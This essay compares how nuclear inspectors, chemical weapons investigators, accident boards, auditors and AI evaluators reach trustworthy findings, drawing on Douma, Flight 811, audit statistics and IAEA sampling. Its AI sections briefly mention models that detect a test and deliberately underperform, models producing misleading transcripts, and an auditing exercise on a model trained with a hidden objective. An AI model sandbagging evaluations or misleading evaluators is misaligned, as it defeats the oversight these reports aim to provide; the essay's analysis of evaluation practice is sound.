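# When an inspecting body's conclusions can be trusted: evidence, independence, access and reporting in AI auditing and other verification regimes

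## What makes an inspector's judgment reliable, and what makes it defensible?

An inspecting body examines evidence about somebody else's conduct and reports a conclusion to people who cannot examine that conduct themselves. Nuclear inspectors do this for governments, and auditors do it for shareholders. Since about 2023, a few organisations have done it for people who want to know what the leading AI companies have built and how dangerous it is.

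Inspection is needed because the party that knows most about the conduct being inspected usually has the most to gain from a flattering account of it. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, makes this point about company accounts. Having managers prepare them keeps the cost down but makes them less valuable to everyone else, so a review by an outside expert is worth paying for. But a lender then has to decide whether to trust the auditor instead of whether to trust the managers.

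An inspection involves four parties. The inspected party is the state, company or laboratory whose conduct or systems are in question. The inspector, whom accountants call an auditor and AI researchers call an evaluator, examines the evidence and reports a conclusion, or finding. An audience relies on the report, and somebody usually oversees the inspector. All four are easy to identify in the nuclear case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a Secretariat that inspects and a 35-member Board of Governors, which IAEA training slides from 2010 list among the agency's policy-making organs. In May 2025 the agency's Director General reported on Iran's unresolved safeguards issues, and in June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to a later account by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. In a company audit the roles are harder to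 separate, because the inspected party usually pays the inspector.

The main inspecting bodies do different jobs. The IAEA checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and IAEA (2015) describes its product as "credible assurances" to other governments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction of chemical weapons, inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged attacks. Financial auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. Accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), determine the probable cause of a crash and recommend changes. Among AI evaluators, METR, an American non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use and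 oversee them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards.

### Right without proof, and documented but wrong

An inspector is reliable if its findings are usually right. It can err by missing a breach or by alleging one that doesn't exist. A finding is defensible if someone who doubts it can follow and check the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. In the investigation of United Airlines Flight 811, one conclusion was defensible but wrong, and another was right but not defensible.

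On 24 February 1989 the forward cargo door tore off a Boeing 747 as it climbed away from Honolulu, and the decompression threw nine passengers out of the aircraft. The door sank in the Pacific. A year later the NTSB, unsure that anyone would find it, adopted a final report without it. The investigators had considered whether a stray electrical signal had driven the latches open or the door had never latched properly. They had United's maintenance logs, which recorded 18 manual operations of the door in December 1988, and a technical analysis from Boeing. According to The Seattle Times' *Terror In The Sky* (1992), the investigator Ron Schleede called the electrical explanation "highly improbable" and concluded that earlier misuse had damaged the locks until they could close over open latches. The Los Angeles Times (1992) later summarized the NTSB's first conclusion as blaming United for failing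 to latch and maintain the door.

Then a Navy submersible brought up the door, in two pieces, from a depth of 14,200 feet. The locks did not have the damage they would have had if the theory were correct. The latches had closed and the crew had locked the door, but something had later driven the latches back to a nearly open position. The NTSB's *Explosive Decompression-Loss of Cargo Door in Flight* (1992) replaced the earlier report and attributed the accident to a faulty switch or faulty wiring. It also criticized the design of the locks and the slowness of Boeing and the federal aviation regulator to act after a similar incident in 1987.

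Before the door was recovered from the seabed, Kevin and Susan Campbell, whose son Lee died on the flight, had blamed a stray electrical signal. They were right that the cause was electrical, but they had no way to show it. Kevin Campbell thought the signal came at about 22,000 feet, whereas the NTSB eventually placed the fault before takeoff. Elliott Maylor, a retired Boeing engineer who studied the case at home, came closer on the timing. He suspected that a safety switch had failed and left the door's control live, so that a ramp worker could have nudged the latches partly open on the ground.

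The NTSB wrote in 1992 that its original belief "was supported by the evidence available at the time". That is only partly fair, because The Seattle Times lists evidence that already pointed the other way. It includes a 110-page deposition in which the ramp worker described a routine electrical closing, and a Boeing laboratory test, run after the 1987 incident, which showed that a stray signal could push the latches past weak locks. Even a thorough file can favor the wrong conclusion, and much of the technical analysis in this one came from the company that had designed the door.

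Still, the documentation that made the finding defensible also made its error possible to catch. The NTSB had said publicly that its 1990 explanation depended on the locks being badly damaged. When the locks were recovered in better shape, nobody could save the theory by reinterpreting it.

Insisting too hard that auditors be able to defend their judgments makes their reports less informative. Arruñada, drawing on earlier work by Grout, Jewitt and Whittington, separates what an auditor can observe from what a court could verify. After years of dealing with a client, an auditor may have good reason to think the company is sounder or weaker than its ledgers suggest, but be unable to prove it in court. If the law punishes auditors severely for whatever they cannot prove, they perform what Arruñada calls "defensive audits". They report only what would protect them in litigation, and sometimes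 add reservations that they privately consider unwarranted.

Arruñada thinks excessive strictness is a worse mistake than laxity, because lax auditors can lose business as their reputations suffer, while an overly strict rule binds every auditor. This argument applies poorly to a treaty body such as the IAEA, because a government that doubts it cannot switch to a competing inspector.

### "We found no breach"

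An inspector who reports finding no breach has described the result of a search. Concluding from this that no breach exists requires an argument about how likely the search was to find one if there were one.

The IAEA's formal wording distinguishes between what its inspectors found and what the agency concludes from it. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) covers 189 states, of which 136 had in force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material, and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider information and access. For 74 of the 136, the Secretariat "found no indication" that anyone had diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared production or processing. From such findings, the agency can draw what is known as the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It did so for 75 states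 for 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61 states with the same two agreements, its conclusion covered only declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Its conclusion was also limited to declared material for 31 states without an additional protocol.

The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* says that before reaching a conclusion about a state, the agency must have evaluated all the relevant information it holds, dealt with any anomalies and inconsistencies, and judged whether any remaining sign amounts to a concern. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) draw a related distinction between the purpose of a safeguards agreement, which is to verify that a state keeps its undertakings, and the technical aim of the procedures, which is to detect an indication that it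 has not. Inspectors in the field look for such indications, and the agency infers compliance later.

Sometimes an inspector cannot reach a conclusion. In a statement to the IAEA's Board published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, the EU noted that the agency had found no indications of proliferation concern in Ukraine in 2025 but could not draw the broader conclusion, because conditions outside Ukraine's control had kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. Another EEAS statement reports that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several facilities in Iran, and attributes this to Iran's lack of cooperation. Iran's stockpile in June 2025 included 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which inspectors have not been able to verify since. Both cases are gaps in what the inspector knows, and it would be a mistake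 to read either as a clean result or an accusation. The meanings of "diversion" and "non-compliance" are also unsettled, and VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, urged the IAEA and its member states to agree on them.

### Discovering a breach and reporting it

The standard definition of a good audit comes from the economist Linda DeAngelo. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and then also reports it. Since both things have to happen, the chances multiply:

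quality = P(discover the breach) × P(report it, once discovered)

An auditor who discovers 90% of breaches and reports 30% of those has a quality of 27%, the share of all breaches that the auditor both discovers and reports. Quality is also "market assessed". Outsiders cannot watch the audit, so their decisions depend on how good they believe it is.

Whether an inspector finds a problem depends on competence and access. DeAngelo's successors write mostly about competence, perhaps because a company's auditor can normally expect to see the books. Arms inspectors and AI evaluators can expect much less access. Reporting the problem depends on independence, meaning freedom from the inspected party's influence over the inspector's appointment, pay, methods, conclusions and publication. Independence can also affect discovery. Arruñada points out that an auditor who does not want to report a problem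 can decline to look for it, and the lack of independence then appears in the data as a lack of skill.

*Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is broader and harder to measure. But DeAngelo's definition leaves out false alarms, so an auditor who accused every client of fraud would score 100%.

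### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines the prior chance of a breach with the inspector's detection and false alarm rates. Suppose an inspector examines 1,000 parties, 200 of whom have committed a breach, so the prior chance of a breach is 20%. The inspector detects 90% of actual breaches (its detection probability) and wrongly reports a breach for 5% of the innocent parties. It therefore makes 180 true adverse findings and 40 false ones, and misses 20 breaches.

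If the inspector reports every adverse finding, 780 parties receive a clean report and 20 of those are in breach, which is 2.6%, down from 20%. If only 30% of adverse findings reach the audience, because the inspected party can influence what is reported or the inspector fears losing the work, the other 70% become clean reports.

| | In breach | Not in breach | Chance of a breach, given this report |
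|---|---|---|---|
| All adverse findings reported: clean report | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| All adverse findings reported: adverse report | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 30% of adverse findings reported: clean report | 146 | 788 | 15.6% |
| 30% of adverse findings reported: adverse report | 54 | 12 | 82% |

A clean report now lowers the chance of a breach only from 20% to 15.6%, which hardly justifies commissioning one. An adverse report is as informative as before, because suppression reduces true and false adverse findings in the same proportion (180 to 40 without suppression, 54 to 12 with it). A reader who suspects an inspector of suppressing adverse findings should therefore heavily discount its clean reports but still take its adverse ones seriously.

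This holds only if true and false findings are equally likely to disappear. If inspected parties fight hardest against true accusations, so that only 30% of true findings are published but every false alarm is, the audience sees 54 true findings and 40 false ones, and 57% of adverse reports are correct. A review that catches mistakes before publication makes adverse reports more reliable. If only a tenth of the false alarms survive it, along with the same 30% of true findings, 93% of adverse reports are correct. In both cases, about 16% of clean reports miss a real problem.

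The result also depends on the starting figure, and a hostile reader will start above 20%. Someone who thinks a breach is as likely as not will put the chance of a breach at about 10% after reading an honest inspector's clean report, and at about 43% after reading the suppressed version.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, had done a similar calculation for company accounts. With the same 20% prior and 90% detection rate, they put the chance of an error after a clean report at 2%. They assumed no false alarms, reasoning that an auditor with a worrying result would keep sampling until any error showed up. This assumption makes little difference for clean reports, where allowing for false alarms raises the unrounded figure only from 2.4% to 2.6%. It matters far more for adverse reports, because it implies that all of them are correct.

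In Simunic and Stein's more uncomfortable example, an auditor's reputation leads readers to expect a test that catches 99% of errors, but the auditor secretly runs one that catches 90%. If a material error was as likely as not before the audit, readers of the clean opinion believe the chance of one is 1%, when it is really 9%. Simunic and Stein think fuller disclosure would not fix this, because readers who cannot watch the work have no reason to believe the auditor's description of it.

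Suppression is just as hard to see from outside. The inspector in the example detects 90% of breaches, but most of its findings are suppressed before they are reported. An inspector that detects only 27% of breaches, raises false alarms about 1.5% of the innocent and reports everything would produce the same 934 clean reports and 66 adverse ones. Better instruments would help this weaker inspector but do very little for the one whose findings are suppressed.

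A long run of clean reports that nobody has overturned is also weak evidence that an inspector is reliable. If only 2% of inspected parties are in breach, an inspector who passes everyone without opening a file will be right 98% of the time but will miss every breach.

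## How does an inspector turn evidence into a finding that survives challenge?

An inspector's past results are a poor guide to whether a particular finding is sound. Anyone who doubts the finding has to check how the inspector got from the evidence to the conclusion, and chemical weapons inspectors have documented those steps in unusual detail. Their most disputed investigation concerns Douma, a town about 10 kilometres north-east of Damascus.

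In April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, which Syrian government forces had besieged for five years. On the evening of 7 April, during a heavy bombardment, reports of a chemical attack on two apartment buildings spread on social media. Videos showed bodies on several floors of one building. A yellow gas cylinder lay over a hole in its roof terrace, and another lay on a bed in the second building. The government denied any attack and accused the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam of fabricating one. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response to the reported attack, a week before the OPCW's inspectors could enter Douma.

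### What happens to a sample

Chlorine gas disappears within hours as it reacts, and the inspectors reached the first building two weeks after the attack, so they looked for the compounds that chlorine forms with materials such as wood, concrete and cloth. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), the inspectors drew up a sampling plan for each site and used their own equipment. They sealed the samples in front of Syrian officials, photographed and filmed the work, and gave portions of the samples to Syria's national authority.

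The samples then went to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff unpacked them with a Syrian representative present. The OPCW (2023) described the next steps in a later report on who carried out the attack. Technicians check each sample's code, description and seal number. They divide it into fresh containers and pack the portions with control samples, some containing a known chemical (positive controls) and some without it (negative controls). They analyse the controls before anything leaves the building. The portions go to two outside laboratories. Staff there check the seals against the chain-of-custody form, which records who has held the sample, and analyse samples and controls alike under written instructions.

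These steps protect against different accusations. A laboratory that finds nerve agent in a negative control has probably contaminated its own work, and one that misses the chemical in a positive control can't credibly report that a real sample is clean. If two laboratories agree, a mistake or bias at either is less likely. If the inspected party distrusts both, it can analyse its own fraction of the sample and publish the result.

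None of this can show what happened at the site before the inspectors arrived. Russian officers had visited the first building on 9 April, and by 12 April Russian military police were patrolling the town. The chain of custody also starts later for some samples than for others. Al-Bab (2018), a blog about the Middle East, noted that 86 of the 129 samples were environmental and 43 biomedical, and that the inspectors had collected all but five of the environmental ones, which a witness had handed over. The team first sent 31 samples for analysis, because they were likely to provide the strongest evidence or would degrade soonest, and sent 13 more later.

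To qualify, an outside laboratory needs an accredited quality system and must pass regular proficiency tests, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The tests cover sample processing, analysis, chain of custody and reporting. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes one of these tests at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where chemists had 15 days to identify suspected weapons compounds in six samples. They had no short list of candidates, because the samples might contain any of a practically unlimited number of relevant chemicals. One laboratory prepares the test and another marks it.

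Under the criteria in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests and have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent. It must also normally take a test every calendar year. If it does not meet these criteria, the OPCW stops sending it real samples and may withdraw its designation. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them under suspension. Exactly four laboratories had published grades below the required standard, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Russia's two laboratories had all As, and China and Iran also had laboratories in good standing, so a government that distrusts Western chemists could turn to laboratories elsewhere.

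A good grade on a proficiency test shows that a laboratory can identify the chemicals in a vial. No such test covers the separate inference that a chlorinated compound in a piece of wood came from a gas attack.

### "Reasonable grounds"

The fact-finding team reported on 1 March 2019. The laboratories had found no nerve agents, as the OPCW (2018) had already announced in an interim report. But one piece of wood from each building contained both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, which forms when hydrogen chloride, a breakdown product of chlorine gas, reacts with a substance found naturally in conifer wood. Phosgene, another poison gas, could explain the bornyl chloride but not the trichlorophenol. Bleach could explain the trichlorophenol, although the inspectors saw no bleach stains at either site.

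The team expressed its conclusions with varying confidence. It found "reasonable grounds" that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine, which is also found in bleach, and was "likely" chlorine gas. It was only "possible" that the cylinders were the source. The team could not tie the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical, because it had no autopsy records and had reached Douma after the burials. The OPCW considered exhuming bodies but dropped the idea after Syria set conditions and time passed. The team did not name an attacker because that was outside its mandate.

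"Reasonable grounds" is a standard of proof, the degree of confidence an inspector needs before reporting something as established. The OPCW's investigators define it as a sufficient and reliable body of information. The International Criminal Court uses a similar phrase for issuing an arrest warrant, requires "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial, and convicts only when the judges have no reasonable doubt. Civil courts in Britain and the United States usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, a standard between those for arrest and conviction.

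The right standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an inspector puts the probability of a breach at p, a false accusation does harm F, and a missed breach does harm M. Accusing is the less harmful choice if (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, or in other words if

p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the inspector should accuse whenever the probability of a violation is above 50%. If a false accusation is nine times worse, as it might be when the accused goes to prison, the threshold is 90%. An inspectorate whose findings open a debate among governments can reasonably use a lower threshold than a criminal court. The OPCW's attribution team, for example, has no authority to convict anyone or to make a final finding that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention.

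With a lower standard of proof, an inspector catches more breaches but raises more false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 inspected parties, 82% of the honest inspector's accusations were correct, and 2.6% of the parties it cleared were in breach. Suppose a stricter standard cuts the inspector's detection rate from 90% to 60% and its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%. Then 97% of its accusations would be correct, but 9% of the parties it cleared would be in breach.

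A lower standard also makes obstruction less useful. Syria refused to let the attribution team visit the sites. If the standard had required fresh evidence from those sites, the refusal would have prevented a finding.

A finding of reasonable grounds leaves room for doubt, but the people who announce it tend to forget this, and the inspectors' careful wording then does little to protect them. In a statement published by the OPCW (2023), its Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the 2019 report on the Douma attack had determined that "highly concentrated chlorine gas had been used", although the team had written that the chemical was likely chlorine gas. He also declared that "the world now knows the facts", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*.

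### The engineer's dissent

In May 2019 critics of the OPCW published a leaked internal assessment by one of its inspectors, Ian Henderson. He thought both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. The hole in the roof terrace looked to him as if an explosive shell had made it, and he could not see how the other cylinder had come through a ceiling and ended up on the bed with its valve intact. The published report had not mentioned his assessment.

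Arias replied that Henderson's work pointed toward who was responsible, which the fact-finding team had no mandate to decide. He said it belonged with the new Investigation and Identification Team, which started work that June. This was a weak answer, because whether a cylinder fell through a roof or somebody carried it upstairs is a question of fact, and the fact-finding team had already commissioned computer models of the fall.

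Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the fact-finding team, had objected before Henderson did. In a June 2018 email that later leaked, he complained that a draft of the interim report overstated the evidence that the cylinders had released chlorine. The OPCW published more cautious wording the next month, so an internal objection seems to have worked at that stage.

Critics also objected that the 2019 report merged all the witness testimony into one account without discussing gaps or discrepancies, and did not explain why the team interviewed new witnesses in October 2018, six months after the first. Leaked minutes recorded that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 thought the symptoms did not fit chlorine. The critics' charge that the team considered no competing explanation for any of its findings is too broad, since the team considered phosgene and bleach when discussing the chemistry, but it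 fits the engineering better. In the main text, the team reported that the damage to the first building was consistent with the cylinder having made the hole, without comparing how well a shell would have explained it.

In February 2020, an OPCW inquiry into the leaks concluded that Henderson and Whelan, whom it called Inspectors A and B, had breached their duty of confidentiality. It said Henderson had played a minor supporting role outside the fact-finding team, and noted that Whelan had left the organisation before much of the analysis was done. Arias said their views lacked evidence.

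The Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers*, a fiercely partisan article, accused the inquiry of trying to discredit the two men and described Henderson as a veteran OPCW official with extensive military experience. The inquiry's points are relevant to how much of the file each man had seen, but Henderson's staff status doesn't affect whether a cylinder could fit through a hole.

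### The second investigation

The attribution team, which reported in January 2023, started by listing the possible explanations: somebody had brought chemical weapons to the buildings, aircraft had dropped them, somebody had launched them from the ground, or opposition groups had staged the scene after a conventional attack. It asked Syria for evidence in December 2021 and got no reply. Russia answered that the team's mandate was unlawful and supplied nothing further. The team also hired a chemist, a toxicologist and two ballistics specialists who were new to the case, had nearly 80,000 trajectories simulated, and commissioned two institutions to drop replica cylinders.

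It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the roof terrace had killed 43 people.

The new chemical evidence was the strongest part of the case. Concrete from the room under that cylinder contained tetrachlorophenol, which has one more chlorine atom than trichlorophenol. According to the team's chemist, adding the fourth atom requires chlorine gas, and no published study has shown bleach doing it. Tetrachlorophenol also occurs as an impurity in an old wood preservative, but the laboratories found none of the preservative itself. A control sample taken 20 metres from the entrance contained no reportable chlorinated phenols.

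One of the designated laboratories also exposed pieces of wood from the buildings to chlorine a second time. Wood that has already reacted heavily has less left to react, so a small increase in trichlorophenol points to heavy earlier exposure. The increase ranged from fivefold to a hundredfold. In the first building, the heavily exposed pieces came from floor level and the lightly exposed ones from about two metres up, as expected of a gas 2.5 times heavier than air.

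The team also examined a copper wire that the fact-finding inspectors had collected from the ceiling in April 2018. Nobody had analysed it at the time, but the OPCW's laboratory had kept it under custody since that May. A forensic laboratory found that the green layer on its surface matched exposure to chlorine rather than ordinary corrosion. Keeping samples sealed allows later investigators to examine questions that the first ones had not considered.

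This evidence makes staging with household bleach very hard to believe. Somebody would have had to apply bleach in different strengths around the first building, treat large pieces of wood with both acid and bleach, rinsing thoroughly in between, and guess which objects the inspectors would sample. They would also have needed to know that chlorine leaves bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol together in conifer wood, which even chemists did not commonly know until the Douma investigation.

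The team answered Henderson's engineering argument without naming him in its summary of findings. Its specialists measured the hole in the second building and judged it large enough for the cylinder and its attached metal cradle. They thought it "possible" that the cylinder had bounced off the floor onto the bed. That removes an objection to an air drop but is not positive evidence for one. To assess the symptoms, the team gave its toxicologist anonymized accounts from 55 people. It also suggested that so many victims died on the upper floors because civil defence advice for chemical attacks was to go up, and in this building the gas was coming from the roof.

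One weakness is that a third party, not an inspector, collected the concrete containing tetrachlorophenol on 8 April 2018, and it did not reach a designated laboratory until 24 July. The team says it could reconstruct who held the concrete in between, and the inspectors' own samples from the second building contained the same compound. Another weakness is that the OPCW's 2019 report also listed tetrachlorophenol in dust from the tunnel to the hospital, where nobody had reported finding a cylinder. There may be an innocent explanation, but the 2023 chapter on chemistry does not discuss that sample.

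The conifer marker's novelty is some evidence against staging, but it also means that chemists had no earlier, undisputed chlorine attack on which to test the marker. The repeat exposure experiment only partly makes up for the lack of such a test.

The team left out evidence that would have made its account more compelling. At least two sources said that Syrian officers at Dumayr airbase discussed chlorine munitions early that evening, but the team could not corroborate this sufficiently and did not rely on it. It also declined to say whether one helicopter or two had carried the cylinders, or who had given the order. These omissions offer some reassurance that "reasonable grounds" required more than the investigators' own belief.

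Assad's government fell in December 2024, which removed the main obstacle to visiting the sites. But renewed access cannot recover the two cylinders, the most important objects. Syria took them into storage in 2018, supposedly for its own investigation, and told the OPCW in July 2021 that they had been destroyed. It never shared the results of that investigation.

People can speak more freely now that the government has fallen. Soon after it fell, medics who had treated casualties in Douma told the news agency AFP that Syrian officials had coerced them into false testimony. The attribution team had already received reliable reports of threats against medical staff. These accounts are a reason to discount denials from witnesses the government could reach, and the fact-finding team had conducted 13 of its 39 interviews in Damascus. Military records, if any survive, might still establish who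 gave the order. In spring 2026, however, the two sides were still arguing mostly about the existing evidence.

### What to do with a dissenter

The immediate occasion was a ruling in Whelan's favor about six months earlier by the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes between international bodies and their staff. According to Whelan (2026), the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction against him and pay damages. His supporters called this vindication, but Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026) pointed out that the case concerned disciplinary procedure, not whether his claims about Douma were true. For the same reason, the OPCW inquiry's finding that Henderson had broken confidentiality rules could not refute his claims.

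The OPCW would have done better to ask engineers with no stake in either analysis to answer Henderson in 2019, then publish his objections and their reply together. Readers who learn of a dissent from a leak will wonder what else is missing. The OPCW in effect got the independent answer four years later, after many doubters had made up their minds.

Publishing every dissent has risks. A hostile government can keep quoting a dissent for years, and could pressure its own nationals on the staff to write one. The file may also identify witnesses who are in danger. But an organisation can keep names and raw evidence secret while disclosing that an inspector disagreed, what the disagreement was about, and how it was resolved.

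Company auditors already have to keep such a record internally. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, requires the audit file to document disagreements within the team about final conclusions on significant matters. NTSB board members can go further and publish dissenting statements with an accident report.

### A procedure that can be checked

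One way to make a finding easier to defend is to fix the criteria before seeing the results. Even an honest inspector who chooses the test after seeing the data can fool themselves. The Douma investigators wrote sampling plans in advance, but part of the chemical signature they later relied on emerged from the investigation itself.

A finding is also easier to defend when it separates observations from inferences. "The wood contained trichlorophenol" is an observation that another laboratory can repeat. "Chlorine gas came from this cylinder" is an inference that depends on chemistry, the layout of the building and the exclusion of alternatives. A critic needs to be able to accept the first statement while disputing the second. Testing alternatives properly means asking what traces each would have left, as the attribution team did with bleach. Showing only that the evidence fits the favored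 explanation is much weaker, because the same evidence may fit another equally well.

The inspected party should be able to correct facts, since it often knows them best, but it should not control the conclusion. Syria and Russia sent written comments on the 2019 report, and the OPCW (2019) published its responses that May without giving either country a veto. Small errors still get through. The fact-finding team used a website that reported a south-easterly wind and an overcast sky on the evening of the attack, while the attribution team used World Meteorological Organization data that showed a south-westerly wind and little cloud.

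Air accident investigation has a clearer rule. International civil aviation rules require the investigating country to send a draft report to the other countries involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. The investigators must either amend the draft or, if the commenting country wishes, attach its comments. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts but keeps them out of its analysis. This protects the analysis only partly, because a company that supplies the technical facts can still steer it, as the Flight 811 investigation showed.

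Financial auditing has the most explicit rules on evidence. The American standards require evidence to be both sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Auditors generally give more weight to evidence from an independent source than to evidence from the company, to what they observed directly than to what they inferred or were told, and to original documents than to copies. If two sources conflict, the auditor must do more work to resolve the conflict. The file must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand what the team did and why it reached its conclusions. The OPCW's chain of custody is stricter than what most auditors use for a bank statement, but auditors have the better rule for recording their reasoning.

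AI evaluators follow these practices unevenly. The leading developers publish capability thresholds before they test a model, but each company writes its own and can revise them. METR publishes its methods and compares models with people attempting the same tasks, so its scores have something like a control. Careful evaluators also look for other explanations of a poor result, such as a broken tool or a model that detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

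In AI auditing, the equivalent of a sealed sample is harder to find. Outside evaluators have often worked through a company's interface and taken its word that the model they tested is the one it will release, and the model may produce a misleading transcript. Reports rarely record disagreement within the evaluation team. There is also no established counterpart to the OPCW's proficiency tests, although researchers at Anthropic came close in 2025 when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it, which three did. Readers would learn much more from an annual exercise of this kind, with each evaluator's grade published, than from accreditation on paper.

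In AI auditing, a company's chance to correct facts can also turn into control over the conclusions more easily than in aviation. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required that they review and approve the text. A company might use such a right only to protect trade secrets, but a reader who sees only the approved version cannot check whether it did.

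## How can an inspector know what it may have missed?

Even an inspector with full control over its report has to tell readers how large a breach it could have missed. Nuclear inspectors can give figures because the IAEA decided in advance how much missing material would matter.

The agency calls this amount a significant quantity, meaning roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb could not be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing.

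An advisory group proposed the first numerical goals in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Besides the quantity, the group gave figures for how soon inspectors should notice a loss, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they could tolerate a false alarm. It described these figures as provisional guidelines. They are still open to dispute, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has published lower estimates of how much material a bomb needs. If 4 kg of plutonium were enough, one significant quantity would be two bombs' worth, and an inspector who could detect only a loss that large could miss the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

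### Checking some of the containers

Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium according to the operator's records. A state that wants 8 kg could empty eight of them and fill them with something else. An inspector who checks containers at random needs to pick only one of the eight to discover the theft. The IAEA calculates how many to check with the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

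Here N is the number of containers, d is the number the state must falsify to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspector will accept. If the inspector checks n containers, they miss each falsified one with probability 1 − n/N, and all d with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

With N = 200, d = 8 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 50.02, so the inspector must check about 50 containers, a quarter of the store. The IAEA would round this up to 51. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed, because an inspector does not check the same container twice, and each honest container it eliminates makes the next pick more likely to be a falsified one. An exact calculation gives 50. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact answer is at most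 three containers lower than the formula's in any case relevant to safeguards.

The IAEA calls a 90% chance of detection a high verification level. The inspector would check 17 containers at its medium level of 50% and six at its low level of 20%.

The formula assumes that every container is equally full. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines that assumption. Suppose four of the 200 containers hold 2 kg each. The average barely changes, so the inspector still checks 51 containers. But a state can now get its 8 kg by emptying only those four, and the inspector's chance of picking at least one of them is about 70% instead of 90%.

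The inspector must also recognise a falsified container after picking it. If the instrument misses half of falsified containers, checking 50 containers gives a detection probability of about 66%. A state can exploit this by taking a little from many containers. If it removes 100 g from each of 80, the inspector needs to check only six to have a 90% chance of picking one, but then has to notice that a tenth of the contents is missing. Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty of measurements that leave the material intact at 1–10%, and that of laboratory analysis at 0.1–1%. A quick radiation measurement could easily overlook the missing 100 g, so inspectors check many containers roughly and send material from a few to a laboratory.

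### Material unaccounted for

Counting containers works for a store, but a reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts plutonium from the liquid. Inspectors there have to treat plutonium like money in a bank account. They compare what should be in the plant with what the operator measures, and call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

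A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg should have 200 kg left. If the operator measures only 170 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg. Every measurement is slightly wrong, and some plutonium stays behind in pipes and filters, so this MUF does not mean that anyone stole 30 kg. For the same reasons, an MUF of exactly zero every year would be suspicious in a plant of this kind.

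The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives the expected uncertainty at a plutonium reprocessing plant as a standard deviation of 1% of the amount handled. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

An inspector must then choose how large an MUF justifies an alarm. To limit false alarms to 5% of the years when no material is missing, it must set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. For the MUF to exceed that threshold 95% of the time, the real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations higher. So the test reliably detects only losses of at least 3.29 standard deviations, or about 263 kg of plutonium (some 33 significant quantities).

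| Plutonium actually missing | Chance that the annual balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

If 8 kg, one bomb's worth, goes missing, the inspector is almost as likely to see a normal result as if nothing were missing. The test could reliably detect a loss that small only at a plant handling less than about 243 kg a year. Reducing false alarms makes losses harder to detect. At a false alarm rate of 1%, which the 2022 glossary gives as an example of a suitable rate, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect rises to about 318 kg.
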